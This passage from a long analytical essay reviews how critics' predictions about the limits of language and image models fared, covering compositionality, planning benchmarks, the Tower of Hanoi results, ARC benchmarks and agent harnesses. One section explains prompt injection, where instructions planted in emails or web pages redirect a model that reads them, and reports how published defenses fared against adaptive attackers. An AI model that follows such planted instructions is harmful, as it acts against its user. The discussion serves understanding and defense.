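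Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt and colleagues reran the published network and found that it was right only 41% of the time on its worst language, where it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". They also found that 179 of the 200 languages in the validation set used combinations of rules that had occurred in training, with only the words and colors changed, so many correct answers could have come from memory.

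Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the language used in the comparison with people, but generated 100 new phrases and tested each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on the other 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the newly introduced color was green but 16% when it was yellow, although the color should make no difference. Nobody has shown that people would do better on these phrases, but Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would.

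The network's failures with new rules followed a clearer pattern. All the rules in its training had produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". Repeating something once means copying it, the task Marcus's network had failed 25 years earlier. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, those networks could not reliably learn such rules, despite having practised shorter and longer ones.

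Lake and Baroni had predicted such failures, writing that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network handle tasks unlike those it had practised on. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) offers two interpretations. People may be able to combine ideas in ways that no amount of practice prepared them for, in which case the network is a poor model of the mind. Or people may also owe this skill to long practice, but have had more varied practice than the network.

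Large language models have had far more varied training, and their results so far are inconclusive. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task without any special training for it, well below the small transformer's score but far above chance.

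## How have predictions about language and image models fared since 2020?

Since 2020, newer models have correctly answered most of the specific questions that critics used to show what language and image models could not do, but critics have kept finding new questions of the same general kinds that models get wrong. Critics and their opponents both count this record in their favor, so it helps to look at what each forecast claimed, about which systems, and for what reason.

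### Questions that GPT-2 got wrong

In January 2020 Gary Marcus had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continue simple stories. In its continuations, two trophies on a table plus another made "five trophies", four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, his article in The Gradient, reports these results and an accuracy of about 20.6% for GPT-2 on his pilot benchmark.

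Marcus thought GPT-2 failed because it predicts words without keeping track of objects and events. A model can easily predict that a number comes next, but the right number depends on what has happened to the trophies. GPT-2 had learned from far more text than earlier networks and still failed, so he thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches. He didn't say that a larger model of the same type would fail the same questions, so the essay only implies a limit forecast.

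In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It reported 157 tests of GPT-3, which was much larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. In one test, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who has a cold and drinks cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice, and it continued the story with "You are now dead."

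In 2022, Scott Alexander tried 15 of the failed prompts on a later version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he counted five to seven correct answers to nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and gave the model 4.5 points out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. The model still said that keys left in a pub were in someone's purse, but it got a similar case right when he phrased it as a question. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the online post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

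These retests overstate the progress somewhat. Marcus and Davis designed their questions to be hard, and dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. A model whose answers vary will do better when retested on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The questions were also on the web, where OpenAI could have collected them for training. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each prompt, and a commenter on the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the prompts. The results were equally good. These checks were few and informal, but they make memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement.

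The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. The retests are evidence against his doubt, at least for these 15 prompts, but no such result could be evidence against his second claim.

### Seven predictions, used twice

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Alexander that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data, he and Davis would find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he agreed. He and Marcus disagreed about whether a later model might stop failing, and GPT-4's failures could not settle that.

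Alexander also made forecasts on Astral Codex Ten that he and Marcus would be more likely to disagree about. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. He suggested a ten-year-old's performance as the standard but didn't specify a set of questions. He had already tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%. He argued that errors like these don't prove that a model lacks the capacity to reason, since nobody would say that a five-year-old lacks it.

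Marcus published seven predictions in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* on Christmas Day 2022. He had heard rumors that GPT-4 would have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and he expected any such system to be unable to build internal models of how the world works. It was therefore clear which systems he expected to fall short and why. The table shortens his wording and grades each prediction for GPT-4 alone.

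| Prediction | Result for GPT-4 | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless and hard to control, with many stupid errors | Correct | Hardly, since he gave no error rate |
| Reasons unreliably, especially in longer cases, but solves many old test questions | Correct | Only if GPT-4 had been almost perfect |
| Hallucinations common and easy to induce | Correct | Only with a rate for "common" |
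| Output too unreliable to connect directly to other programs | Largely correct in 2023 | Yes |
| Not AGI; without aids, can't beat Meta's program Cicero at the game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile robot | Correct as far as anyone has shown | Yes, but few people expected otherwise |
| Alignment with human values still unsolved | Correct | Hardly |
| Scaling helps only to a point, and more structured systems eventually take over | Not due until 2032 | Not by testing GPT-4 |

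Marcus's second prediction, made before GPT-4 appeared, was that it would solve many of the individual questions in earlier tests. The 15 correct answers in the retests therefore don't refute him. The prediction also shows that he no longer treated those questions as evidence of what the architecture could never do.

The fourth prediction is the most useful because engineers could check it. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 followed complex output formats less than 40% of the time. It reported that a newer model did so 100% of the time when software blocked any token that would break the format. Marcus had also predicted that developers could not match what users say to what users want reliably enough, which a correct format doesn't guarantee. But by 2026 he called Claude Code, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands, genuinely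 impressive, though still too error-prone to trust.

When GPT-4 came out, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that it was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3 and had roughly the same limits. A reader who commented on his newsletter thought his first prediction was almost impossible to get wrong, the second had failed because GPT-4 could answer physics questions and reason its way through a maze, and the third depended on what "common" means. The second verdict seems too harsh, since a model can solve some problems and still be unreliable, but the complaint about wording is fair.

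Shortly before GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Marcus republished the list with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5". He disclosed this at the end and said he had been "right on the money" the first time. He had also trimmed a few lines, including one of the original's more specific claims, that GPT-4 would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice.

The same list of seven sentences described GPT-4 and the best models of 2025 about equally well, so it did not capture how much had changed between them. METR's time horizon rose from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for the best 2025 models, which is a large difference for someone deciding whether to use a model.

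Marcus concluded in *GPT-5* that the model failed "in all the same qualitative ways as its predecessors", including at chess, reasoning and vision. He acknowledged that it answered several of his first queries correctly and began to fail only when he tried images. He said his most mistaken prediction was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

Marcus also cited a new study from Arizona State University, which found that chains of thought stop working on problems unlike those in the training data. He wrote that this was true "even in the latest, greatest models", but the researchers had trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch to control exactly what was in the training data. The result supports his explanation for such networks but provides little direct evidence about GPT-5.

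### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Alexander wrote that the errors of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, would probably go away within months. The program could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. A reader called Vitor replied that the program made such errors because it lacked an "actual internal world model", and that fixing them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

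Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's $100 bet on five image prompts. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. The others involved a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a fox wearing lipstick and a farmer holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

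The bet covered any image generator, whatever its design, so it was a forecast of what image generators could do by a set date. Vitor took the bet because he thought there was a limit to what the models could do, and his loss is evidence against that view only to the extent that the five prompts required what he thought the models lacked.

The standard was also lenient. Suppose a model gets each scene right in only one picture out of ten, and the attempts are independent. It has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten pictures for a given prompt (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts.

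Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures as successes. Commenters objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, had his raters look at the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the bell on the llama's tail was unclear and the robot with the basketball did not look like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

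Surge AI ran the test again in January 2024 with five raters and two newer models. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat prompt, getting nine pictures out of ten right, and on the farmer prompt, getting two out of ten right. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. Traders on a prediction market had given a 62% chance that Surge would declare Alexander the winner by then, so they too had underestimated the difficulty.

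On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes correctly on its first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, counting the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Alexander was badly wrong about "a few months" but right about three years. Vitor was wrong that these scenes required human-level AI, unless 4o counts as human-level. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar mistake in 1979, when he predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry.

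Alexander's post began by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but did not accept that 4o had mastered compositionality in general. The prompts had been public for three years, and developers could have trained on pictures made to resemble them. Marcus asked 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also found that it could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That was not one of the bet's five prompts, so memorizing those prompts can't explain all of the progress.

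Alexander had also reported that 4o could not get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and cannot keep all of it in mind. If he is right, models will handle longer and longer prompts but never every prompt. Marcus thinks the failures show that the model never learned a general way to combine parts. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing prompts that have few but unusual parts, such as a single five-legged dog, with prompts that have many ordinary ones.

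Marcus ended with a new forecast that people would still easily find such counterexamples at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". The forecast has a date, a class and at least the outline of a mechanism. It doesn't define "easy", but he reported needing less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures, which could serve as the basis for a definition.

### An object on a pushed table

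In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains it.

The forecast specifies a class of models, an exact question and a cause, and it applies to models of every size. It failed within a year, because the first version of ChatGPT, whose underlying model was trained on text and code, could answer the question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the example in *Situational Awareness* (2024) to argue that critics underestimate the next model. He cited GPT-4, a weaker counterexample because it was also trained on images.

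Marcus noted that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had no information about 2022, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the transcript of LeCun's interview, which explains the answer. Human trainers could have taught it the answer afterwards, but it also handled many everyday questions about objects that were not famous examples.

LeCun was wrong to conclude that because no text explains this, no model can learn it from text. Stories in which someone bumps a table and the glasses fall over give a model indirect evidence about what happens to objects on a table when it moves. LeCun's broader view is that text carries too little information about the physical world for human-level intelligence. A correct answer to one question about a table does not refute that view, but he named no other question that text-trained models would always fail.

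### Plans and puzzles

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues more narrowly that language models which generate one token after another cannot plan by themselves. He thinks they retrieve plans that resemble those in their training data instead of working out what each action will change. To test this, he and his colleagues built a set of planning problems called PlanBench. In one of them, Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and a program checks the list.

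A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic but replaces words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones. The two versions are equally easy for a planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the original problems and almost none of the disguised ones, as we would expect from a system that relies on familiar text. In September 2024, the best of the ordinary language models that Kambhampati's group tested solved 62.6% of the original problems, and none solved as many as 5% of the disguised ones.

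OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that required at least 20 moves. Kambhampati and his colleagues call such systems large reasoning models, to distinguish them from LLMs. The group's earlier results clearly did not carry over to o1. The next section discusses whether o1 still belongs to the class that could not plan.

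The next year, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered every language model's score, though by less than in earlier studies. The gap that Kambhampati identified has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, and "cannot plan" is no longer an accurate description of it.

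In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can grow without limit. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. According to Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved eight discs. Giving the model the solution procedure did not help.

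The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255. If Claude had solved seven discs 80% of the time and every move carried the same risk of error, it would have solved eight discs about 64% of the time (0.8^(255/127) ≈ 0.64). The actual drop was much steeper, so independent errors at a constant rate cannot fully explain it. The Apple team also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed.

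Critics of the paper made several objections of very different quality:

- **Some puzzles had no solution.** This is correct. In a river-crossing puzzle, the larger versions were impossible with the boat provided, and the researchers had counted them as failures.
- **The answers were too long.** This is correct for tall towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, 13 discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of about 64,000. But eight discs need only about 2,550, so the limit doesn't explain why Claude failed there.
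- **People fail too.** Marcus accepts that many people would get eight discs wrong, and calls this a weakness in the argument. His answer is that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that AI should combine the strengths of both. That is a reasonable demand, but failing to meet it doesn't show that a model can't reason.
- **Models can write a program that solves the puzzle.** They often can, but the program is a textbook exercise, and the Apple team was asking whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

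A widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made some of these points. Marcus points out in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the rebuttal began as a joke, that an AI model wrote much of it, and that it contained errors. The point about the impossible river crossings is still correct.

Later in 2025, a team led by Elliot Meyerson solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they did it with a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Their software prompted the model for one move at a time, gave it the procedure and the current position, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The model could evidently work out each move. In the Apple experiment, models had failed to keep track of a long sequence in a single run, and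 here the software kept track of it for the model.

A 2026 Tufts University study compared two robot designs on a version of the same puzzle. One used a vision-language-action model, a relative of the LLM that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The other combined a neural network with a symbolic planner. Marcus reports that the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which was new to both designs, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the vision-language-action models never did. The hybrid also used almost 100 times less energy.

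These are strong results for a hybrid on this task, and they fit Marcus's view that networks generalize poorly beyond their training. They are weaker evidence about what language models can't do. The language models in Apple's experiment easily solved the puzzle with four discs, so the robots' failure must come partly from their training or from the difficulty of controlling an arm. Marcus notes that the researchers built the hybrid for this task, while he would like a general system that works out what each task requires.

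### Instructions hidden in data

A language model that reads an email or a web page for its user may follow instructions that someone else has put in the text. This is known as prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully remove the problem.

The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor to a website types a command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all in the same way to predict the next one. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions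 inside it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. The NCSC therefore advises developers to limit the damage a model could do if it follows such instructions.

Measurements from the same autumn support this view. In October 2025, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defenses, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. In November, Anthropic reported that only about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, but said this was still a meaningful risk.

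A low failure rate is less reassuring against attacks than for multiplication, because attackers choose the inputs and can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

This forecast is also unusually hard to refute. One successful model refutes most forecasts of a limit, but blocking many attacks doesn't refute this one, because the next attack might succeed. Developers would need a guarantee that follows from the design, like the database cure. They might get one by building a network that keeps instructions and data separate throughout, or by putting a model inside software that prevents it from acting on untrusted text. The NCSC's reasoning would still hold for models without that protection.

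### Which predictions could have failed?

| Claim | Class | Reason given | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's errors call for other approaches (Marcus, 2020) | Networks trained to predict text | They don't track objects and events | Later models passed the retested examples; wider claim unsettled |
| GPT-4 will have seven failings (Marcus, 2022) | Models built like GPT-3 | No internal models of the world | Mostly right, but mostly too vague to fail |
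| GPT-5 will have the same failings (Marcus, 2025) | As above | As above | Broadly right, but blind to large gains |
| Placing objects correctly in pictures needs human-level AI (Vitor, 2022) | Image generators | No world model | Wrong for the five prompts |
| Failures at combining parts will stay easy to find (Marcus, 2025) | LLMs | Inherent limitations | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Text can't teach what happens on a pushed table (LeCun, 2022) | Models trained only on text | No text explains it | Refuted |
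| LLMs can't plan by themselves (Kambhampati) | Models that generate one token at a time | They retrieve plans | Right about GPT-4; wrong about reasoning models, if they count |
| Reasoning models break down on longer puzzles (Apple, 2025) | Reasoning models of early 2025 | No general procedure | Right about the models tested; one language model has since managed 20 discs with help from software |
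| Prompt injection may never go away (NCSC, 2025) | LLMs | Instructions and data share one stream | Not refuted |

Models could handle most of the specific examples in this record within three years, but they still fail at some tasks in categories such as "physical reasoning" and "compositionality". Those failures do not always count as a success for the critics, because a prediction such as "reasoning will still be unreliable" remains true whether a model fails half of all questions or one in a thousand. LeCun's forecast was precise enough to be proved wrong, which makes it more informative than most of the predictions that have held up.

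Marcus argues that single prompts reveal little about a general ability, because a model may have memorized them. He is right, but this applies to failures too. A few bad pictures that a skilled critic found in an hour don't show how often the model fails. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus cites a 2026 review from Caltech and Stanford as evidence that the problems persist. The review catalogs many kinds of failure but doesn't show whether they are becoming rarer.

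One commenter on the GPT-4 retest wrote that nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so critics may fairly keep naming abilities that each new model lacks. That justifies saying that a model is not yet generally intelligent, but not that an architecture can never acquire a particular ability, because the ability named changes each time. Another commenter replied that if a class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep scoring poorly.

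Marcus had the beginnings of a suitable measure in his pilot benchmark of 2019. If he had written new questions by the same rules every year, the results would show whether accuracy had levelled off below a stated standard. PlanBench comes closest to this, since a program can generate new problems, disguise them and make them longer. It has also produced the most informative record of the cases here, with large gains on short problems and a persistent weakness on long or disguised ones. (The ARC benchmarks, which Marcus also cites, belong to the next section.)

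### Bets for 2027 and 2029

Marcus's dated bets are easier to grade than his lists for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He predicted that in 2029 AI will not be able to explain what is going on in a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language (The Next Web, 2022), or convert mathematical proofs from the literature into symbolic form (Fortune, 2022). Musk never took the bet, but anyone can still check the predictions in 2029.

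In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks. They kept the tasks involving films, novels, code and proofs from an earlier list, dropped the kitchen task, and added others such as writing legal briefs without invented cases and learning almost any new video game within hours. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus pays $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage pays $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

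Three of the tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI completes only the other seven tasks, Marcus wins. Brundage needs at least one achievement that very few people ever manage, and the judges will have to decide what "caliber" means. The standard for converting proofs is much clearer. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage proposed testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to convert all 20 correctly.

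Neither deadline has passed, and no panel has ruled on any task. The post *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus' further forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page gave a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI would achieve more than two of his five tasks for 2029. These figures are now old. They are compatible because forecasters expected progress to be fast enough to disprove Marcus' 2022 prediction but too slow for Brundage to win the bet.

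Both lists test what AI can do, without specifying how it must work. Marcus would lose the bet if a neurosymbolic system passed eight of the ten tasks, even though he has recommended that kind of system for decades. If he wins because no system writes a great novel by 2027, that won't show that language models could never write one.

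## Did the prediction fail, or did the architecture change?

When o1-preview planned much better than earlier language models, Kambhampati's group put it in a separate category. Critics who do this say the new system is outside the class their forecast covered, and defenders of language models reply that the critics redefined the class after the forecast failed. The same dispute arises whenever a system gets past a predicted limit by writing out its reasoning, searching, running code or using a harness. More test results rarely settle it, because both sides accept what the system did and disagree about what the forecast covered.

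The ARC benchmarks are the best case for examining this dispute. Their creator, the AI researcher François Chollet, said in advance what language models couldn't do and why, and later explained publicly how one had done it.

### Puzzles that a model can't memorize

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, every shape might fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only concepts that young children understand, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't look it up.

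In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that language models store a huge number of small programs, fetch the one that fits the prompt and apply it. They fail at ARC because no stored program fits and they can't assemble a new one. He gave the shift cipher as another example. Models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common online, but not nine. (McCoy and colleagues had measured the same pattern in GPT-4.)

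Chollet thought the limit was intrinsic because a neural network is "a big parametric curve". He thought going beyond it would take "a different type of model". He favored program search, in which a system tries combinations of basic operations until one of them reproduces all the example pairs. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so he wanted the search to be the outer structure of the system, with neural networks suggesting which combinations to try.

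Patel asked whether a language model might score 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but didn't rule it out, and he said that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still rely on memory. Jack Cole's system, the best one built on a language model at the time, scored 35%. It needed millions of generated puzzles and further training on each test puzzle, without which it would have scored 1% or 2%.

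Patel also described a rival forecast by researchers optimistic about language models. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning when it leads to a correct answer, and thought this would be fairly easy and take at most a couple of years. Chollet's intuition was that this would be the hard part, though he called it an empirical question.

### Chollet's explanation of o3

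Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the result "proves that architecture is everything", arguing that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

If architecture means the fixed plan by which a network computes, nothing in Chollet's account shows that it had changed. He assumed that o3 had an ordinary language model at its core. He had also told Patel that self-driving cars and language models have "the same architecture" because both use transformers, and by that standard o3 very probably has the same architecture as GPT-4. Chollet's claim makes sense only if "architecture" includes the way a system uses its network.

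He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, each of which is a program in ordinary language, while another model judges which ones look promising. He said he was speculating. In his view, this search explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. But the published figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which o3 writes one long chain of thought per attempt and software then chooses among the answers. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

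Chollet acknowledged two differences between o3 and the hybrid he had wanted. o3's programs are written in words, so it can't run them to see whether they work. It also depends on human examples of reasoning, whereas AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself.

His explanation of why the older models failed still held after this result. His forecast of the remedy was less accurate, because the successful system was much closer to what the optimists had described to Patel, and it arrived within months. The expensive run passed the 80% he had doubted, though the cheaper one did not. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so we can't tell how much the training helped. To his credit, Chollet wrote at once that everyone's intuitions about AI needed to change.

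He also expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, on which a smart person would score over 95%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the main advance in that year's competition was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and tries to improve it. Some entrants wrapped such loops around commercial models. Others used networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training, so a good ARC score doesn't require a language model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

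### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. At launch the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. People could solve every game, but OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score only 48% on the published ones.

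All the leading models scored below 1% on ARC Prize's official test. ARC Prize excluded harnesses that developers had built for the games, to measure the model's intelligence and not the programmer's. The difference showed in a trial with Duke University, where Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 games played by two newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Chollet had said that reasoning models like these could build new programs, yet they still made the type of error he had predicted for systems that retrieve old ones.

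In July, OpenAI blamed much of the failure on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

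In response, Chollet ruled out any harness that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them. This is a good rule for a forecaster too, because a tester can apply it without knowing whether the model will pass.

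### What Astra's two scores measure

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 on unpublished games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

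The table compares these scores with Sol's and with those reported for two models from November in a column in the Argentine news outlet Infobae. Sol's row comes from OpenAI's own tests on the published games, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Minimal harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and uses compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
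| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

Both of Astra's scores depend on software as well as the model, since a network can't play a game unless some software shows it the screen and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide after each move what it will need to remember, and is the better figure for comparing companies. The 99.9% score shows that the network can work out almost all of these games when it keeps its earlier work. The adapter stores and condenses the model's output but adds no knowledge of the games.

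The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off, well above its best Standard score. Its Standard score without reasoning was 35.2%. With reasoning off, the adapter should have had little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from how it handled the conversation. But the headline overstates the point, because better models also raised scores a great deal. Similar settings brought Sol only to 38.3%, and the best score in the minimal harness rose from about 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November.

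Astra's result also refuted an expectation of ARC Prize's staff, who had thought that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't consider this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Does Claude Code vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

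Gary Marcus draws a broader conclusion from harnesses, that AI companies quietly adopted symbolic methods while claiming in public that scaling was enough. He made the argument in a 2026 interview summarized in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. He cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. A study cited by Infobae estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

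That percentage is weak evidence, because the network's knowledge is in its weights, not in lines of code. Marcus made a stronger argument earlier, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). He claimed that language models can't check their own work, so developers would have to abandon them or "use them as components in larger systems". He praised AlphaProof, in which a language model proposes steps in a mathematical proof and Lean, an ordinary program, verifies them. A coding agent works similarly when it writes a program and then runs tests on it. The essay names a weakness, a remedy and a reason the remedy should work, and Marcus published it about seven months before Anthropic released Claude Code.

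Software rules also do some things that training does not. Training alone brought OpenAI's model to 93% on the company's test of following exact output formats, and software that blocks invalid tokens produced the rest of the improvement.

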